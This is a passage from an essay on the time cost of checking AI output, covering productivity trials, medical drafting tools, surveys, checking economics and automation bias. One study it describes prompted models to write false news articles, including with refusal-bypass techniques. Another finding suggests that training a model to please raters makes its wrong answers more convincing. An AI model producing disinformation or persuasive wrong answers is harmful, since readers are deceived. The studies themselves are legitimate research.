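Narayanan's product search is quick to check because the request was for any product that fits. If the official asks for the cheapest one that fits, she can still confirm in a minute that the suggestion meets her requirements, but she has to go through the other products herself to rule out a cheaper one. Legal research is like the literature review because a lawyer has to read the cited cases and also look for cases the tool missed.

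*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* describes healthcare as needing especially heavy verification and software engineering as needing less, because automated tests do much of the checking. That is true of code with good tests, but tests don't help with checking architectural decisions.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* puts product strategy and frontier research in its hardest category, and architectural decisions are hard for the same reasons. These tasks are new, so a person has to specify what she wants, and no program can check the result, so she also has to verify it. A new algorithm with a good set of tests takes less human effort, because an agent can use the tests to correct its own mistakes. The person still has to work out what to ask for, since a failed test shows that the output is wrong but not what the right output is.

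### What it costs to check false articles

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of writing and checking when the writer is trying to deceive. They asked seven language models for false or misleading news articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. For each topic, they asked every model both to invent an article and to distort a real one. They repeated each request with seven prompting methods, ranging from a plain request to techniques for getting around refusals, for a total of 5,880 attempts.

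An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, then fact-checked the articles. Huang and colleagues took the cost of writing from the models' usage records. They estimated the cost of checking from the length of the agent's transcripts and added 2.5 cents for each search. The averages below leave out refusals and unusable output.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Fact-checking (US cents) | Ratio |
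|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0× |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7× |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2× |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0× |
| All models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4× |

The ratios differ mainly because some models are much cheaper to run than others. The cost of writing varies about 33-fold, while the most expensive articles to check cost only 40% more than the cheapest. Searching made up almost two-thirds of the checking cost, which works out at four to five searches per article.

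These figures exclude human time. They also understate the cost of a complete check, because the agent could search only public information and couldn't settle claims that needed an expert or private data. And they compare the cost of checking with the cost of machine writing, not human writing, so a check that costs 169 times as much as the draft can still be worthwhile if it costs 22 cents and the article would have taken a journalist all afternoon.

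Deliberately false articles also differ from ordinary office drafts. Huang and colleagues found that the invented articles often combined real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with experts who don't exist, and it is hard to confirm that a person doesn't exist. The official's tool is meant to produce a correct briefing, most of its statements will probably be true, and she may have supplied the sources herself. Its mistakes may be hard to see, but nobody designed them to deceive her. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that training a model to please raters may also make its wrong answers more convincing, so the difference isn't absolute. Even so, the VEX-Bench ratios are about disinformation, and it would be a mistake to use them to estimate the cost of checking a briefing.

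### When an explanation makes the check shorter

Many AI tools explain their answers, but an explanation doesn't always spare the person checking from having to rebuild the producer's knowledge. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI system says only that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

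The drawn path helps with checking only for some questions and answers. If it crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. A path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation would help in that case if it showed the shortest path to each exit, just as the official could check a claim about the cheapest product more easily with a complete price list.

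To test this idea against existing evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They then looked at whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the 24 cases where the explanation didn't allow verification, the pair did better in only three, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation did allow verification. Five cases aren't many, though, and Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves. Those five tasks may also have suited collaboration for other reasons.

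Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which features had influenced the AI's answer, for example by highlighting words in a film review that the AI had classified as positive. The highlighted words may be positive even though the review as a whole is not. By contrast, one highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles where Einstein was born. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer, and a person who rejects it then has to solve the problem from scratch.

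If a person can always tell when an AI system is right, even an inaccurate system can improve her accuracy. Suppose the system classifies 10% of images correctly, and she is right 80% of the time working alone. If she accepts the system's correct answers and does the rest herself, she is right 82% of the time. But by the break-even formula, a tool that is right 10% of the time saves time on a 60-minute task only if prompting and checking together take less than six minutes.

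Later work supports the general idea and shows that ordinary explanations seldom meet the condition. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition maths problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

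In larger tests with AI raters, more accurate models didn't give reasoning that made their errors easier to detect, and the most accurate ones tended to do worst at this. Rewording the reasoning didn't help. The two methods that worked both added new information, one by comparing a maths solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem and the other by using an outside fact-check.

Irons and colleagues tested explanations on a task closer to office work. Participants judged whether AI-extracted answers about three science news articles were correct, when about 30% were wrong. Some had the full article, some its three most relevant paragraphs, and some an AI-written explanation. People with the paragraphs or the explanation were faster than those with the full article. Those with the paragraphs were also about as accurate, but those with the explanation missed more errors. The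 researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may still be better for checking more complex answers.

*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a larger study that found a similar problem when AI helped with the checking. Researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to judge AI answers, some with an AI assistant and some without. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but where the AI was wrong, the share of errors that people caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

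Links to sources don't solve the problem on their own, because someone has to open them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations and links reduced overreliance on AI, although few participants inspected the evidence behind the links. *VArify* (2026) notes that a long list of citations can create a lot of reading, and cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) trusted wrong answers too much when they came with a helpful-looking diagram.

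## What timed experiments and workers' own reports show

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves by timing people at work, or ask people how much time they think they saved. Asking is far easier, but the answers can be badly wrong. In one experiment that did both, participants believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

### An early trial with experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines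 of code.

Each programmer listed real work the project needed, such as a bug to fix, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

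Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after finishing the tasks they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

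If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a typical participant would have guessed that it would take about 149 minutes without AI, while the trial's estimate is 100. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would turn out long and which short, but they misjudged how much difference AI made.

The programmers recorded their own hours, so the 19% also depends on self-reports. But recording how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. The hours also included changes that other contributors requested in code review, so the trial counted some repairs that it would have missed if timing had ended at the first submission. It didn't count faults that both the programmers and the reviewers missed, although Becker and colleagues say these are rare in projects with such strict standards.

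### How much of the slowdown was checking

To see where the time went, Becker and colleagues recorded the programmers' screens and labelled their activity to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time prompting, waiting for answers and reviewing the output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time.

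On a task that takes 119 minutes, 9% is about 11 minutes. If the programmers had spent no time reviewing and cleaning up, and nothing else had changed, the task would still have taken 108 minutes, 8 minutes longer than by hand. The 9% is a rough guide to how long checking took, because it includes repair and the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately.

Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown to more than checking. They considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help. They also knew their own code very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older software relied on it. The researchers call this part of the analysis speculative because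 the trial was too small to test each cause properly.

The AI's unreliability led to a lot of checking. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand. This took the full time of a failed attempt, which is W + C + H in the formula for trying once.

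Automatic tests don't remove the need for this kind of review. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's tests, according to a short research update from March 2026 in METR's *Notes*.

The programmers' expertise matters because it makes H small. Someone who knows exactly which line to change has little time to save, so prompting and checking can easily take longer than doing the work. The slowdown seemed larger on the kinds of tasks the programmers knew well, and several said AI helped most with unfamiliar ones. One programmer was using a feature of the version-control software for the first time and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

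Trials with other kinds of tasks have found savings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues argue that tasks designed for experiments are usually self-contained and need little knowledge of existing code, which puts the AI at less of a disadvantage. Their trial used real work on familiar projects, so it is better evidence about experts maintaining old software than about programmers in general.

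### Newer tools, and programmers who won't work without them

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives results from more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In the table, a plus sign means tasks took longer with AI and a minus sign means they took less time.

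| Programmers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had started to save time, but both newer intervals include zero, so neither rules out a small loss. METR (2026) thinks the trial probably underestimated the savings because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

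More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the offer less attractive. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

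Suppose a programmer has one task that takes 2 hours either way and another that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut her total time from 22 hours to 4. If she submits only the first task, the trial will show no time savings for her.

This argument assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its participants believed AI was saving them time when it wasn't. If programmers' beliefs about this are mostly wrong, the missing tasks might be similar to the ones they submitted. But someone who expected a task to take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it probably wouldn't be wrong about the entire difference.

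Two further problems affected the tasks that programmers did submit. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Other programmers found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

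METR describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown, but its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed programmers up materially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing tasks and people, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

### Comparing one AI model with another

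METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, so no one had to give up AI. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (gives it extra training for a particular purpose).

People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it didn't measure how either group compares with people working unaided. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast, the total speedup from Fable 5 over unaided work would be about 3.6. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the total would be about 1.8, and if it slowed people down, the total would be below 1.8.

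Because the task is fixed, participants can't hold back work they would hate to do by hand, and counting only active human time avoids the question of how to treat the wait. But the task is easier to check than most. A participant can run the program and time it, although she also has to make sure that the faster version still trains the model properly. The 1.8 may therefore not apply to work that takes longer to check, such as the official's briefing.

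### Reading time and writing time in hospitals

Researchers can study checking more closely in medical software, because it logs when a doctor opens a patient's message, starts a reply and sends it. Some hospitals now use AI to draft these replies, which the doctor has to review before sending. If the drafts help, writing should get faster, but reading may get slower because the doctor has to read the draft as well as the message.

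Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a large Dutch hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians saw the patient's message alongside a GPT-4 draft, then chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They chose the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept hardly any of it. The table gives median times in seconds. The medians for reading and writing don't add up to the median total because they can come from different messages.

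| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Used the draft and kept a substantial part | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started from the draft but kept almost none of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing and 19 more seconds reading than those who started from a blank page. The 4-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who discarded most of the draft took the longest overall, as the formula for a failed draft would predict.

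These comparisons aren't from a randomised trial. The clinicians chose when to use the draft, and they may have started from a blank page when a message needed only a short answer. Replies written from a blank page had a median of 34 words, compared with 54 for replies that kept much of the draft. Nobody asked patients whether the longer replies were more helpful or just wordier. Even the clinicians who started from a blank page had a draft on the screen, so the study has no group that worked entirely without AI.

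Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded messages that took more than ten minutes to read or six minutes to write, about 4% in each case, reasoning that someone had probably interrupted the clinician. That makes sense for estimating how long a typical reply takes, but it would also remove any case in which a misleading draft sent a doctor searching through a patient's record for 15 minutes.

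An earlier study did have a comparison group without drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians, 70 of whom never had the tool. In the group that got it first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, while median reply time fell from 70 to 60 seconds and later rose to 65. Over the period of that initial fall, reading time for physicians without the tool rose from 21 to 22 seconds and their reply time fell from 58 to 56. According to Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, the increase in reading time was statistically significant, but the change in reply time was not.

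AI drafts may make the work feel easier without making it faster. In a five-week pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less emotional exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, similarly found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Feeling less burdened is a real benefit, but people asked how much time AI saves may judge by how tired they feel.

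AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, have done somewhat better. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Physicians using a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2% less). Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

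The average time per note with Nabla fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to 24x7, a magazine about medical technology. Part of this 41-second drop would probably have happened anyway, since 9.5% of the original time is only about 26 seconds. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole 26-second saving came from those visits, it would be almost a minute and a half per visit.

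A drafting tool may save more time here because a visit note takes longer to write than a short reply, and the doctor can check much of the draft from her memory of the conversation. Our official could do the same if she had already read the sources. The trial can't confirm this because it measured total time in the note without separating reading from writing. Physicians reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies with both scribes. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* cautions that the trial was short and took place at a single medical centre.

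In a second randomised trial, groups began using an AI scribe at different times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe also cut documentation time by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day without making the notes worse.

### What workers report in surveys

Surveys cover many more jobs than these experiments, but they usually rely on people's own estimates of the time AI saves and the time they spend dealing with its mistakes. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, surveyed 3,200 people for *Beyond Productivity* (2026) and reported that nearly 40% of the time saved with AI was lost to rework. At that rate, someone who thinks AI saves her five hours a week would keep about three. Workday counts checking output as rework, along with correcting and rewriting it, so the figure covers more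 than repairing work that someone has already accepted.

Foxit, which sells software for editing and signing documents, found almost no net time saving. Executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but they spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users said they saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking, a net loss of 14 minutes.

Both results come from subtracting one large estimate from another. The executives' gain would disappear if they saved 6% less time than they thought, and the other users' loss would disappear if they saved 7% more. In METR's first trial, the programmers' estimates were wrong by about 39 percentage points, so the Foxit survey can't show whether either group gained or lost time.

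The subtraction may also count some checking twice. A person who says AI saves her four hours a week may have already subtracted the time she spends checking. If so, subtracting it again makes her net saving look too small. The Workday figure has the same weakness unless every respondent understood "time saved" to mean time saved before any checking or correction.

Both companies also sell AI features for office work, and a survey showing that people waste time on unreliable output gives customers a reason to buy a better product. This commercial interest doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to look closely at how the companies define their terms.

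METR sells no such product, and its survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. In one question, METR asked how much faster AI made their work. In others, it asked how much more valuable AI made their work, for example by having them estimate how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them.

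The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. The respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, around the time of METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. They weren't the people in that trial, though, and most of them weren't maintaining large open-source projects.

The sample is far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents were METR's own staff or people they knew. METR examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious.

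### Why people misjudge the time they save

Lefkowitz's comparison of prompting to a slot machine suggests one reason. When a tool usually fails but occasionally finishes an afternoon's work in a minute, the success is memorable and the failures are easy to forget. If a worker saves 60 minutes on one task and loses 10 minutes on each of the next eight, she has lost 20 minutes overall, but she will probably tell her colleagues about the first task.

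Checking is easy to overlook because people do it in small pieces. A programmer who reads a suggestion, runs it, rejects it and tries a different prompt may spend only a few minutes on each step, and she may remember all of it as writing code. To estimate the time saved, she must also imagine how long the task would have taken by hand. If a draft appears in seconds, she may compare those seconds with an afternoon of writing and forget the hour she spent revising the draft.

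Workers who report time savings may also be counting tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Suppose the dashboard takes 2 hours with AI and would have taken 20 hours by hand. A researcher could correctly report saving 18 hours on that task. But if she would never have built the dashboard without AI, she has spent 2 hours she could have used for something else, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how useful the dashboard is.

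*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes between the speedup on tasks people would have done without AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now that they have it, and the increase in the value of their work. This distinction may explain why respondents to METR's survey reported a larger increase in speed than in value. It also complicates estimates based on output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but METR's Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies its researchers are more than twice as productive, rather than eight times.

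METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable employees' work has become. They may be better placed than individual workers to judge whether a dashboard was worth building. But they see less of the time people spend checking, and in Foxit's survey the executives were the ones who reported a net gain.

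## How much to check, and what checkers miss

The calculations so far have treated checking time as given, but whoever receives a draft can decide how carefully to check it, if at all. In Lijo's thought experiment, one analyst spent 28 minutes longer than the other because she compared the draft with the company filings. Whether a check like hers is worth the time depends on how often the tool gets figures wrong, how many wrong figures the check catches, and how much work each missed one causes.

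### When a check saves time

Let q be the tool's error rate and d the share of faulty drafts that the check catches. As before, C is the time the check takes and K is the rework that one escaped error causes. The check takes C minutes whether or not the draft is faulty. It prevents an escaped error only when the draft is faulty and the checker notices, which happens with probability qd. Checking therefore saves time on average when

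qdK > C

which is the same as saying that the error rate is above C/(dK).

Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an escaped error takes 600 minutes to fix. The check saves time on average if more than 15/(0.8 × 600), or about 3.1%, of drafts are faulty. If one draft in twenty is faulty, the check prevents an average of 24 minutes of rework per draft and is worth doing, but if only one in fifty is faulty, it prevents less than 10 minutes of rework and takes longer than it saves.

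The threshold depends heavily on K. If an escaped error takes 100 hours to fix, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. If fixing it takes less than 19 minutes, the check loses time even when every draft is faulty, which is why people rarely fact-check brainstormed ideas. The threshold also depends on the share of errors the check catches. A 15-minute check that catches only 40% of errors has a threshold of about 6.3%, because it takes the same time for half the benefit.

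The rule is slightly too favourable to checking, because someone still has to fix the errors it finds. If each fix takes an hour, catching an error saves 540 minutes instead of 600, and the threshold rises to about 3.5%. A backlog of other work for the same reviewer would raise it further.

The rule also counts everybody's time equally. If the official skips a check, she saves 15 minutes, but a colleague may have to do the ten hours of rework. Someone who counts only her own time, and never has to deal with the consequences, has no reason to check anything.

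### A better tool can let more errors through

Suppose the tool improves and its error rate falls from 4% to 3%, which takes it below the threshold. The table shows the average time people spend checking and reworking each output.

| Error rate | Choice | Minutes per output | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Check everything | 19.8 | 8 |
| 4% | Check nothing | 24.0 | 40 |
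| 3% | Check everything | 18.6 | 6 |
| 3% | Check nothing | 18.0 | 30 |

With the old tool, checking takes less time overall than not checking, and 0.8% of outputs still contain an error afterwards. The better tool makes it faster to skip the check. Total time falls by almost two minutes per output, but 3% of outputs now contain an error, nearly four times as many as before. The new tool's error rate would have to fall to 0.8% for its unchecked drafts to contain as few errors as checked drafts from the old one.

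Over 1,000 outputs, the people who used to check them save 250 hours, and the people who deal with uncaught errors spend an extra 220. The organisation saves 30 hours overall, but those who receive the faulty work may reasonably feel that the tool has got worse.

The case for dropping the check is also very weak this close to the threshold. At an error rate of 3%, checking everything takes only 36 seconds more per output than checking nothing, and it prevents 24 escaped errors per 1,000 outputs. If an escaped error took 625 minutes to fix instead of 600, the two choices would take the same time. Few organisations know K that precisely, so it would make sense to keep checking until the error rate is well below the threshold.

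### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers have long faced the same choice about the parts they buy. W. Edwards Deming, an American quality-control statistician, discussed it in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. According to Baudin (2017), Deming thought that acceptance sampling, in which a factory inspects some items from each delivery, wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products.

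Deming's alternative was to inspect either every part or none. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the choice depends on the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of defective parts is above that ratio, all of them should be inspected, and if it is below, none should be. When all the parts are equally likely to be defective, every inspection has the same expected benefit, so either all are worthwhile or none are. This is the same as the rule for AI drafts with d equal to 1, since Deming assumed that inspection catches every defect.

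In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even defect rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, so testing them all wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits. In another, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every one.

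Deming also assumed that the factory tests every finished product and that a product with a defective part always fails the test. A bad circuit could therefore cost the company a repair but could not reach a customer. Most AI drafts have no such final test. The official's briefing goes to the minister once she signs it, and a wrong figure may go unnoticed until a journalist finds it.

The all-or-none conclusion fails if the checker can tell which drafts are riskier. Suppose half the drafts have a 5% error rate and the other half 1%, so that the average is 3%. Checking only the risky half takes an average of 13.5 minutes per output, compared with 18 for checking none and 18.6 for checking all, and leaves an error in 1% of outputs. The same reasoning applies within a draft. The official can look up every waiting time and skip the background paragraph that everyone in her department knows.

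Even a factory that chooses "no inspection" has to keep checking enough parts to know that its supplier's defect rate is stable, SPC for Excel cautions. That is harder with AI tools because providers keep changing their models. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines how lawyers could justify relying on AI, notes that performance often varies even within a named version. Estimating a 3% error rate to within half a percentage point would require carefully checking about 4,500 drafts. A large company might manage that, but the official can't.

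### Why people catch fewer errors than they expect

The share of errors caught, d, is the least certain number in the rule. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives two reasons to expect it to be low. Operators who only supervise a machine lose the skill needed to judge its work, and people are bad at staying alert when watching something that rarely goes wrong.

Psychologists later divided the problem into complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and automation bias, which means relying too heavily on its output. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. They found that complacency is most likely when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of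 scientific editing, explains that automation bias leads people either to accept incorrect output or to miss a problem because the system didn't point it out.

Feigh mentions the effort of making a correction, but checkers' attitudes to AI matter too. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data, and those who already had a favourable view of AI were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system.

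The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer, such as people asked to judge whether a stranger would commit another crime. The four that found no bias all gave experts a task that resembled their real work, and three other studies that did so found much less bias than the rest. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest some of the published error rates come from people with little reason to check carefully.

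Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

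If checkers of AI drafts behave like this, better tools will make each check less effective. In Wolfe's experiments, the targets became 50 times rarer, but the share of images with a missed target fell only to about a twelfth of its earlier level, from 3.5% to 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because scanning an image for a few seconds is a different job from comparing a report with its sources. A checker who reads through a briefing and waits for a figure to look wrong depends on noticing something odd, while one who looks up every figure doesn't.

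Asking people to be more careful may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare targets, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. Lapses of attention seem to be a large part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked when the thoughts of 60 participants drifted during a search, and they attribute most misses to that drifting.

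### Law students checking an AI assistant

An experiment from 2026 tested how well people check generative AI on a real legal task. When the defendant in a debt lawsuit doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without a trial. Court staff first have to confirm that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that in 4% of them, staff working without AI had missed defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over.

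Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether a case meets each requirement. It supports each answer with quotes from the case files, and a program confirms that each quote appears there. After training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. The students with the assistant took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement, and their average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%.

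They saved the most time on facts that could be anywhere in a long file, such as the date of the last payment, and almost none on finding the contract, which is always in the same part of the file. As Narayanan's rule would predict, the assistant helped when confirming an answer was much quicker than finding it.

The students were less successful at improving on the assistant. On average across the published figures, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, only a point less than the students who used it. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of its mistakes. If so, the students must also have overruled many correct answers, or their accuracy would have been above 96%. The checking rule leaves out these false alarms, which waste time and can turn a correct draft into a faulty one. Students using the assistant also sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation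 on a case that unaided students had judged correctly.

The assistant made little difference to how many of the rarest and most serious defects students caught. Students without it caught 8 of 11, and those with it caught 9. It helped more with excessive claims for money, where the number caught rose from 11 to 17 out of 18. All the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so even the unaided ones worked in better conditions than court staff do.

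### Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox

A lawyer preparing a document for court has more to lose from a missed error than most people who use AI at work. Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland, therefore predicts in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency gain from AI will bring a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, so the net value to lawyers will often be negligible.

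Yuvaraj's argument, which LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* describes sympathetically, starts from two flaws in the technology. A language model learns patterns in text rather than the facts behind them, so its output has no built-in connection to the truth. It is also opaque, so a lawyer can't decide whether to trust an answer by looking at how the model reached it. Yuvaraj then turns to lawyers' duties to be honest, act with integrity and not mislead the court. A lawyer who signs a document stands by everything in it, and Yuvaraj concludes that she must exhaustively verify whatever a model has produced, with more checking for more important documents.

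In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. He doesn't say lawyers should never use AI, but he cites a finding that even tools made for law firms gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), this figure comes from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues on research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering.

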